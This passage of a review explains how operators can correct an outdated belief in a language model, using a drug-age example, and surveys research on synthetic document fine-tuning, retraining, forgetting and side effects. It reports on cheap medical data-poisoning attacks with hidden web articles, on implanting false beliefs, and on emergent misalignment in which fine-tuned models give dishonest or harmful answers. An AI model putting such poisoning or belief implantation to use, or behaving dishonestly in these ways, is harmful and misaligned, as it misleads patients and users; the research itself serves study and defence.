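Lin and colleagues found that generating more paraphrases and question-answer pairs soon stopped helping, but generating more Active Reading text still helped at four billion words. On SimpleQA, training on this text worked as well as giving the same small model the right article. On FinanceBench, where many questions require reasoning from the facts, putting documents in the prompt worked far better. This again suggests that a model recalls trained-in facts more easily than it reasons with them.

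An earlier method, EntiGraph, also generates varied text, by writing about the connections between the people, things and ideas in a source. Its developers call training on this text synthetic continued pretraining. Lin and colleagues report that the method had taught fewer facts than question-answer pairs but had generalized better, and they left it out of their own comparison.

When they added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the fine-tuning file, the model recalled substantially fewer of the original facts. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and adding much more ordinary pretraining text restored recall. With these changes, they trained an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia, and it beat the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on factual questions. An operator may therefore need different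 training settings to teach several hundred guidelines than to teach one.

### Training a model to believe a tag in its prompt

SDF needs a new set of documents and another training run for every change. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model once to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They wrote about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, along with documents that assumed each fact was true. They trained the model on these documents, each preceded by a tag containing the fact it assumed. They also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, so that the model would learn to leave out facts that had no bearing on the request.

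A reply counted as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. Reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for following the fact without citing it raised the rate further, but it also trained the model directly on the measure used to judge it.

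The researchers also translated the model's internal activations into likely words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model produced many such terms when it read a false fact in the tag, while the trained model produced almost none. Argument was a harder test for the trained model, which still held to the fact in 47% of conversations after two rebuttals from the user, or 55% with reinforcement learning. The original did so in fewer than 1%, but models given ordinary SDF on a single fact held to it more often than either.

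The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the tag about 90% of the time, but it followed the tag without citing it in at most 20% of replies. Sutradhar and Roger count a citation as a failure because they want the model to behave as though it had always known the fact. But for a clinic, "according to the information provided, pitolisant is for patients aged 6 and over" is a good answer.

They also measured whether training on so many falsehoods weakened the model's sense of what exists. They asked whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the mineral olivine and the made-up mineral "orrenite", were real or fictional. From the probabilities of the two possible answers they calculated

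*p* = *P*("real") / [*P*("real") + *P*("fictional")],

and then subtracted the average for the invented things from the average for the real ones. A difference of 1 means that the model separates them perfectly, and 0 means that it can't separate them at all.

| Model | Average *p*, real things | Average *p*, invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
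| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole decline came from the models accepting invented things as real. They were as confident as before about real things, and famous fictional names such as Hogwarts caused much less confusion. The cause may be that the documents confidently describe made-up people, effects and discoveries. If so, documents that contain only real things should do less damage, but this experiment can't confirm that because all 25 ordinary SDF models had learned false facts.

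Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool and do not recommend it for models in public use. In a clinic's chatbot, the tag would be a serious weakness, because the model would accept a wrong dose inside it as readily as a correct one.

### From implanted falsehoods to true corrections

Most of these experiments implant false beliefs rather than correct them, but the training procedure is the same for both. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a true update looks the same to a model as a false one if it contradicts the model's earlier knowledge. (The paper mainly covers how such training can cause wider misbehaviour, which a later section discusses.) The result should therefore depend on how plausible the new claim is to the model.

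The pitolisant correction is fairly easy by that standard. It contradicts older drug labels but not basic medical knowledge, so it most resembles the false events from just before the cutoff, which SDF implanted well. If the model's training text ends before June 2024, the operator can make the claim even more plausible by presenting it as a dated event. Text from 2023 contradicts the claim that pitolisant has always been approved for children, but it is consistent with a report that the FDA lowered the minimum age a year later.

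A trained-in belief may also hold up better if it is true. The debates in Slocum and colleagues' tests challenged false beliefs by pointing out real contradictions, whereas someone arguing against the updated age can cite only outdated labels. A retrieval system with current documents would also support the trained-in fact. On the other hand, the belief an operator wants to correct may be more deeply rooted than one about a golfer's decision in 2022. A model may have been trained on thousands of documents from many years that all give the old guideline, and the results for the 24 false facts give only a rough idea of how much training it takes to outweigh that.

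Slocum and colleagues trained one model on synthetic text about 20 true facts, and their stricter probes classed these facts as true. This shows that training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily make a model represent a fact as false. But the researchers used the true facts as a comparison for the false ones, not to correct wrong beliefs. Active Reading taught true facts on a large scale, but the model had never properly learned most of them, and teaching a missing fact is easier than replacing a wrong answer.

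Other work uses synthetic documents for purposes closer to correction. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) proposes updating outdated knowledge in two stages. The model trains first on text about the new facts, written by a larger model, and then on instructions that discourage outdated answers, invented answers and needless refusals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their own specification, the text that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Two models with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This shows that synthetic documents can change more than isolated facts, but these documents were about values rather than medicine or news.

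The most direct test would be to give a model a false belief and then train it on the truth. Le-Cascarino set out to do this in *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small course project with 34 eligible questions. An experiment of that size can't establish how easily corrections work in general. A belief that SDF has just added may also be easier or harder to remove than one the model learned gradually from many independent sources during pretraining.

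### Documents that mention the old claim

An operator writing corrections also has to decide whether the documents should mention the error. An article titled "Pitolisant is not just for adults" contradicts the old claim but also repeats part of it.

A denial in one part of a document evidently doesn't cancel what a model learns from the rest. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of each synthetic document, stating that somebody had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were false. When asked, the model readily identified such documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted plausible false facts about as well as training without the warnings, and only egregious ones were implanted less well.

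The comparison isn't exact, because those documents went on to support the false claim at length after the warning. A real correction argues against the error throughout, so it is probably less likely to reinforce the error. Sutradhar and Roger avoid the question with a final edit that removes every allusion to the fact being replaced. But the model may then keep confirming the old version alongside the new one, as Davidson and colleagues warned.

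One kind of framing did block learning completely. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false facts, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer asserted any of the false facts. An operator should therefore not build a training file from conversations whose system prompt tells the model to answer as if the minimum age were 6, because the model may learn to follow that instruction instead of learning the age.

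A reasonable compromise is for most documents to state only the current rule and for some to describe the old one as history: "From 2019 until June 2024, the FDA approved pitolisant only for adults." The model can learn that sentence word for word without learning anything false. The test questions should still include "Is pitolisant only for adults?", because a model that has learned both versions may give the right minimum age when asked for it but still answer yes to this question.

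## Retraining on corrected data

Retraining usually means changing the larger body of text that a model learns from, whereas synthetic documents add a correction on top of what it has already learned. The term can refer to continued pretraining on corrected text, repeating the later training stages, or training a new model from scratch on a cleaned collection.

### Three jobs and their costs

Continued pretraining on a mix of corrected text and replayed earlier training data preferably starts from the base model. The resulting model still has to go through the later training stages before it can serve as an assistant.

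Developers fine-tune the base model on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning. To retrain on corrected data, a developer corrects the conversations and the rules for rating answers, then runs both steps again from the base model. Developers seldom publish these conversations and rules, so outsiders who want to do the same have to substitute their own.

Repeating the later stages of training does little to correct a belief that comes from pretraining. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who planted harmful text in 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. The text's effects persisted through instruction training and reinforcement learning. The later stages still need checking, because a rating program that marks "adults only" as correct would teach the model the old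 answer again.

To train from scratch, the developer cleans the whole collection, pretrains a new model on it and then runs the later stages.

A common rule of thumb for the computing involved is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

A model with 400 billion weights, trained on graphics processors (GPUs) that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need about 1,700 GPU-hours for continued pretraining on one billion tokens. Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 25 million GPU-hours. The table uses these figures, which leave out failed runs and the time needed to prepare the text.

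| Job | What it keeps | Who can do it | Computing and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens | All the old weights, as a starting point | Anyone with the weights and hardware | About 13 hours on 128 GPUs |
| Repeating the later stages | The pretrained weights | The developer, or others with their own data | Varies widely; reinforcement learning is slow because the model must write answers before anything can rate them |
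| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | Nothing | Usually only the original developer | About 65 days on 16,000 GPUs, then the later stages |

### Correcting the training text

Somebody first has to find the passages behind the error, whichever text the developer trains on. A word search for "pitolisant" near "adults" finds some of them, but it misses pages that use only the brand name, pages in other languages and tables that list "18+". It also misses text that only implies the old rule, such as "We waited until her eighteenth birthday to start the drug." That sentence teaches the model the old minimum age without stating it, in the same way that synthetic documents teach a new one.

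An embedding search catches more of these passages, along with many that are harmless or already correct. A language model can then classify each passage as supporting the old claim, rejecting it or reporting it as history. The model needs the current drug label in its prompt because it may hold the same wrong belief.

The developer can then remove the passages, rewrite them or outweigh them with new text. To see how these compare, suppose 10,000 documents give the old age, 1,000 give the new one, and nothing else in the text tells the model which to expect. If the model gives the new age a probability *p*, its total loss on that token is

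*L* = −*n* log *p* − *o* log(1 − *p*),

where *n* is the number of documents with the new age and *o* the number with the old. The loss is lowest when *p* = *n* / (*n* + *o*), so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. Suppose also that the search finds only 60% of the outdated documents.

| Change to the collection | Old age | New age | *p* for the new age |
|---|---|---|---|
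| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Remove what the search found | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Rewrite what the search found | 4,000 | 7,000 | 64% |
| Remove it and add 9,000 new documents | 4,000 | 10,000 | 71% |

Removal alone leaves the old age four times as common as the new one. Rewriting does better because each rewritten document lowers the count for the old age by one and raises the count for the new age by one. Real text also contains cues such as dates, so the model may answer a question that begins "As of 2026" with the new age even when the old one is more common.

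Removing every mention of the old rule would also delete accurate history and perhaps the only pages that give the doses. If a page was correct when it was written, adding the date is often enough.

Routine data cleaning can also undo a correction. Developers remove near-duplicate pages, often by comparing short runs of words. If one word changes in a 500-word drug label, the two versions still share about 98% of their five-word runs. A program that checks new pages against old ones would probably treat the revised label as a copy and drop it. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates only within each month's text, partly because of this risk.

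### Eleven years of monthly updates

*TiC-LM* is the largest test so far of continued pretraining over successive periods. It uses 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on the first release and then updated it on each of the 113 later ones. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart.

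The metric is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The table compares each method with the last model trained from scratch, which had seen text from every month.

| Method | Perplexity on older months | Perplexity on the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 8.5% higher | 1.1% lower |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher |
| Half replay, with a learning rate that falls over the years | 0.2% lower | 1.6% higher |
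| Equal shares for every month so far | 0.1% higher | 4.5% higher |
| New model from scratch every two years | 0.3% lower | 3.8% higher |

A model updated on half old and half new data, with a falling learning rate, nearly matched a series of models trained from scratch on older text and beat them on new text, using 2.6 times less computing. However, the updated model had the advantage of more training, with 440 billion tokens by the end compared with 220 billion for the last from-scratch model. When both had trained on 220 billion tokens, the updated model's perplexity on text from older months was 2.5% higher.

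Models trained on equal shares of each month's pages did poorly on new text because, by the last month, new pages made up less than 1% of each update. A correction that appears only in the newest text would have little effect on such a model.

How much replay helps also depends on how fast the subject changes. On documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, the model trained only on new text had a perplexity 7.3% above the reference, and half replay cut this to 3.9%. On documentation for PyTorch, a library from 2016, replay made results worse. The model trained only on new text matched the reference, while half replay was 3.3% worse and equal shares 12.6% worse. Outdated beliefs arise in subjects that change, so an operator correcting drug guidelines may need less replay on that subject than on others. Li and colleagues suggest future work on adaptive replay, filtering older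 text and date-stamping documents.

Training on newer text doesn't teach a model every newer fact, either. The models often became best at predicting the facts in a given month's Wikipedia only after training on web pages from years later. If a guideline changed in June 2024, the new version may be rare in that month's pages and common in pages from two years later.

All these results concern predicted text rather than answers to questions. Accuracy tests were too noisy to use at this scale, so the study doesn't show how often an updated model would give the new fact when asked.

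### Why new facts damage old ones

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment that tracks particular facts. The researchers invented 64,000 people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. They trained a model with 44 million weights on differently worded biographies of these people and tested it on wordings it had not seen. Then they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people.

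The model's performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model learned the new facts with longer training.

Replay, which mixed in biographies of the original people, reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover what it had forgotten, but didn't prevent the early collapse. An operator who stops a short run as soon as the model gives the new fact could therefore release it when its loss of knowledge is near its worst. Operators should test the model on the neighbour and unrelated questions at several stages of training, not only at the end.

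Zucchet and colleagues also looked for the cause of the forgetting. They found that the model's attention patterns, which select the relevant name in the text, barely changed during fine-tuning. They then reproduced the same forgetting in a network of 256 neurons that had no attention and had learned 8,192 pairs of items. These results suggest that the forgetting occurs in the layers that store the associations, where adding new ones seems to overwrite parts of the old ones.

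Forgetting was much milder when the new training covered people already in the model's training data. In this version of the experiment, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as 120,000 other people. After initial training, the model was reliably right about the celebrities and right about half the time on the others. Fine-tuning on the less common people raised their accuracy to nearly 70% without the rapid collapse. The results show that how often a fact appears in training matters, and they suggest that strengthening a partly learned fact is safer than adding a new one.

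A wrong belief falls between these cases. The model already associates pitolisant with narcolepsy, but training has to replace one of the attributes it learned for the drug. The experiment added people and strengthened existing facts but never changed a known person's employer or city, so its results apply to corrections only by analogy. The experiment's model was also tiny, and its facts had no logical connections that might help it retain them.

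### Small amounts of false medical text

A missed passage matters more if a small amount of text can do harm. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested whether it can in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They used the Pile, a widely used training collection, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

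According to TechSpot, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. When the researchers reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the answers still contained wrong information.

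That 7% would include mistakes the model might have made anyway. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a figure closer to the effect of the false text, a 4.8% rise in harmful completions when the researchers used prompts designed to elicit them.

The quantities are also small in absolute terms. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that the same 0.001% share, or 20 million tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. That is about the size of the standard file that Slocum and colleagues used to implant one belief by synthetic document fine-tuning. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, describes articles hidden in a web page's code, where a training program could collect them but a person reading the page wouldn't see them.

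TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on requests and replies, repaired the models afterwards. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) says retrieval also failed, but it is brief and informal and gives no figures on this point. These results are discouraging for general repairs, but less so for targeted ones. Instruction tuning teaches a model how to respond to requests, and the training examples need not mention the planted claims. A notice or a set of documents about one known error gives the model much more information about that error.

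Ordinary tests didn't reveal the damage. The altered models scored about as well as the unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks, which is a strong reason to write test questions about the particular error. The researchers' safeguard leaves the model as it is and compares its medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. It detected 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The database also needs updating, because one that still lists pitolisant as an adult drug would flag the corrected answer as misinformation.

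### Who decides what counts as an error

On June 20, 2025, Elon Musk said that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and removing errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. He wrote that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". His post is quoted in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite* (Ngo, 2025).

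Generating 15 trillion tokens of text is possible but would cost between $12 million and $60 million at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid for synthetic documents. Checking the text is harder, because nobody can read that much, and a model that rewrites text according to its own beliefs will copy its mistakes into the new collection.

The proposal also didn't define what counted as an error. A week before the post, a gunman in Minnesota had killed a Democratic state legislator and her husband. Fast Company (2025) reports that Musk cited the attack as proof that the far left was "murderously violent", while Grok replied that the evidence didn't support that claim. Musk also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. He asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for training. Business Today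 (2025) describes these as statements that were politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

xAI released Grok 4 in July, less than four weeks after the post. That is too little time to rewrite a full collection and pretrain a large model on it, unless the work had started earlier. Outsiders couldn't check. The company published no system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted. It also didn't disclose the training data or methods, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

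The nearest public counterpart to the proposed corpus is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI launched in October 2025. According to Wikipedia, it grew out of a conversation about how Grok used Wikipedia and other sources. Grokipedia had 885,279 articles on October 28, while English Wikipedia had more than 7 million (Michigan Public, 2025). Researchers in Dublin later compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles. Many Grokipedia articles were close to Wikipedia's version, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning, Trinity College Dublin reports.

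Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but PolitiFact (2025) found no way to see what had been edited and no explanation of whether a person or Grok decides which changes to make. Training data is even harder to inspect. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and the company could simply delete that line. If someone had removed those sources from the training data instead, there would have been no instruction to find, and xAI would have had to retrain the model to restore them.

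xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and the choice of text remains with the company. In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on internal data, including their own work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

The pitolisant correction is easier to defend because the FDA sets the approved age and publishes the date of each change. Many medical claims have no such authority. Deleting the 2011 Cochrane review of antibiotics for children, for example, would remove an accurate record of what the evidence supported at the time. Anyone who edits a training collection should keep the original passage, the new wording, the source, the date and the name of the person who approved the change. The next developer to retrain the model can then reverse a correction that turns out to be wrong.

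## What else changes when a belief is trained in

Training changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions on other subjects, so a clinic that corrects its chatbot's belief about pitolisant may change other behaviour too. The most closely related side effects are errors about other facts, such as the minimum age for a different drug. Training can also affect how well the chatbot follows instructions and whether it admits that it doesn't know something. In some experiments, models gave harmful or dishonest answers on subjects that never appeared in their training files.

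### Errors about other facts

Researchers call a false statement of fact a hallucination, but in the experiments described here the term usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question with ten sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets. They then fine-tuned the model on files with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions outside those files.

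The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the file, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the file, but its accuracy had fallen. When the file contained only unknown facts, the model answered 96% of the highly known test questions correctly at the peak and 56% after 50 passes.

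A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · *K* − 8.3 · *U*.

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the file. If half the facts in the file are unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones should score 40.1%, while one that has learned all the facts should score 36.4%.

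Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping at the peak or removing the unknown facts. Neither is much use to an operator who is training the model to teach it a new fact. Stopping early also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that models kept improving on reworded questions after memorizing the trained answers.

The amount of damage depends on what else is in the training file. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of that group and kept the other half for testing. In further runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about the remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never encountered.

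When the replaced questions were about birth years, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 55% to 25%. Replacing the questions about any of the other attributes also cut accuracy on that attribute by more than half. Accuracy on questions about real people and places fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%.

Including some familiar examples of the affected attribute in the file kept the decline gradual until unfamiliar examples dominated. Without familiar examples, even a few unfamiliar ones did serious damage. A correction file for pitolisant should therefore include minimum ages that the model already gives correctly for other drugs.

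The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After training on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, accuracy dropped by 17% on questions that used similar words but asked something different, and by only 7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. An operator who tests only paraphrases of the trained questions could miss this damage, so some neighbour questions should keep the trained wording but name a different drug.

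Dang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage at the end of training. They trained a model on unfamiliar facts alone, then finished with familiar ones, which made up 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the people in the test set came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples throughout the training data worked less well. The repair also helped with attributes that the final examples didn't cover, so it did more than restore the answers in those examples. However, Chang and colleagues found that facts fade when training moves on to other text, so the operator should check that the correction has survived this last stage.

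### Why new facts displace old ones

Dang and colleagues link the errors to changes in the model's attention. After training on unfamiliar facts, their model gave less weight to the person's name in the question. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that attention barely changed and concluded that the forgetting happens in the layers that store the facts.

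An experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data. In some runs they trained only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons involved in recalling facts.

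| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known facts outside the file still right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the file | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers avoided most of the damage because the model learned almost none of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers taught it the facts but did as much damage as training the whole model. The change in attention that Dang and colleagues observed may result from changes in the feed-forward layers, since attention works on the output of those below it.

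Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model was running out of capacity to store facts. They taught it the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak after the model was taught a million places with blended names, but no more than 4 points after a million with codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference.

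Their explanation is that the network represents similar names by similar vectors. To a first approximation, learning one new fact changes the model's score for an answer about an old place by

change = push towards that answer × overlap between the two places' vectors.

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, while learning the same fact about a code has little effect on Milan. The model keeps an old fact if its answer leads the alternatives by more than these pushes can reverse. The formula is a simplification, but forgetting did increase with overlap. Across four kinds of name, from codes to name-like, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, with larger drops for names more similar to those of real cities.

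Correcting the model on pitolisant changes a fact about a drug already in its training data, so these results apply only by analogy. They suggest that the facts most at risk are those about drugs the model represents similarly to pitolisant. These may include other narcolepsy drugs and perhaps drugs with similar names, such as the cholesterol drug pitavastatin. The neighbour questions should cover both kinds.

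Self-distillation was the most effective remedy in these tests. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full file with a second loss that penalized it for drifting from the copy's predictions. Accuracy on the left-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary training, and the model learned almost as many new facts. LoRA and penalties on the size of the weight changes gave little protection. Final accuracy was 78–84% with those methods and 91% with self-distillation.

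This method resembles replay, but it compares the predictions on the new training examples. That could interfere with correcting a wrong belief, because the saved copy would still give 18 as pitolisant's minimum age and the second loss would pull the model back towards that error. An operator could avoid this by applying the second loss only to the rest of the file.

### How many facts an adapter can hold

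LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, often called an adapter, which might limit how much else a correction changes. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* by training adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 3,000 facts the model didn't know. They then asked the model all 21,036 questions in their collection, including 2,732 that the original model had answered correctly whichever set of worked examples it was given.

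The table shows the runs with one familiar fact added for each new one. A lost fact is one the model always gave correctly before the training and never gave correctly afterward. MMLU is a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| New facts | Facts lost, of 2,732 | Refusals to answer | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
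|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,189 | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 816 | 68.1 | 36.1 |
| 10 | 709 | 0 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| 50 | 275 | 0 | 67.5 | 31.3 |
| 100 | 425 | 1 | 66.9 | 31.5 |
| 500 | 802 | 1 | 65.5 | 29.7 |

The model learned the new facts almost perfectly in all these runs. But training on ten facts did more damage than training on 50 or 100, so a small file isn't necessarily safer. After training on ten facts, the model named the French town Alençon 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers. Pletenev and colleagues attribute such repetition to a small file with a large share of new facts. They also used a learning rate 20 times that of Kaplan and colleagues, which may have made the damage worse.

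*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* reports that the original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information", and that almost all the trained models lost this ability. This may be because every example in the training file gave an answer. The loss would be serious for a clinic, whose chatbot should be able to say that it doesn't know a dose. The training file should therefore include some questions for which the correct reply is "I don't know".

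The adapters were probably nowhere near full. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on random token sequences, which contain no patterns and can only be memorized. Most of their adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. Pletenev and colleagues' adapter had about 1.8 million weights, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 3.5 million bits. A five-token answer takes about 85 bits if all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens are equally likely, so 3,000 such answers would need about 255,000 bits, or 7% of the capacity. This is a rough estimate, because Tan and colleagues used smaller models, but it agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that interference causes the damage long before capacity runs out.

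An adapter can also retain information that nobody meant to teach it. When Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some of the training answers, fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. If a clinic builds its correction file from real patient letters, its chatbot or a shared adapter file could therefore reveal details of those patients.

### Following instructions and finishing answers

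Fine-tuning can damage the way a model replies even if it leaves its factual knowledge intact. Synthetic documents don't contain a user's request or the end of an assistant's turn, so the model gets no practice at answering a request and then stopping. Apollo Research, for example, got replies that resembled web pages, and some answers in the tests of TRACE were unfinished.

Ordinary knowledge tests may not reveal these faults. *Knowingly Wrong* reports a test of Qwen3.6-27B after fine-tuning on questions and answers about a single changed fact. The model's MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original's. But its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as those about format, was five to eight points lower after training on a false version of the fact than after training on the true one. Even training on the true version reduced this ability somewhat.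 The clinic should therefore include requests such as "answer in three bullet points" among its unrelated questions, and read some complete replies to see whether they end properly.

### From bad code to bad character

Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model broadly harmful or dishonest, a surprising side effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Later studies found the same effect after training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

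Few operators would deliberately train a model on such material. *Knowingly Wrong*, published in November 2026, therefore looked at wrong answers with no harmful content, on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, a model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times to make them more wrong. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, the mildest wrong answer was Madrid, and the most extreme was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

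They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and then asked it two sets of unrelated questions, one from Betley and colleagues and the other from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On the first set, 4% of answers were misaligned after training on the mildest wrong arithmetic, compared with more than 60% after training on the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the training answers were less believable to the original model. General knowledge changed little, so the misalignment wasn't simply a result of overall damage to the models.

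The trained models also seemed inconsistent. When they wrote freely, their answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on. But when they chose from a list that included the true answer, they still gave it the highest probability. The researchers call this internal inconsistency and suspect that it causes the misalignment.

### Changing one fact at a time

Nonsense about the Eiffel Tower differs greatly from a guideline update, so the researchers next changed single facts. They chose 12 that the model firmly believed, including the results of votes. For each, they collected answers to questions about its background and consequences, along with related tasks such as planning a trip or drafting a quiz. One dataset gave the true outcome, and two gave the same false one.

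To write the first false dataset, the researchers told a model to answer questions incorrectly, based on a particular claim, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the second, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which Britain had stayed, and told it that it knew this to be true. They then trained Qwen on only the questions and answers, without these instructions.

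After training on the first kind of false data, every model asserted the false claim, but the models differed in how much of the old belief remained. The researchers measured this with a truthfulness probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated statements. A large positive result means that the model still represents the old fact as true, and a negative one means that the false claim has replaced it.

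Models that retained more of their false belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and 0.77 on the AISI test. The 0.96 excludes the model trained on a false claim about Pluto, which was more misaligned than its retained belief predicted.

For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story did less harm than the instruction to assert the claim. For the other, a fact about mitochondria, the two did about equal harm on the AISI test. Most models trained on the coherent story had a surviving belief below zero, so they had largely accepted the new claim.

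These results fit the idea that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert what it still represents as false, but they don't prove it. Twelve facts are a small sample, and the two false datasets differed in more than how believable they were. A model told to give wrong answers and hide that they are wrong may write text that teaches dishonesty, even after the instruction is deleted. Models trained on the coherent story were also less misaligned at the same level of surviving belief, so belief can't be the only factor.

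### Why filters miss the risk

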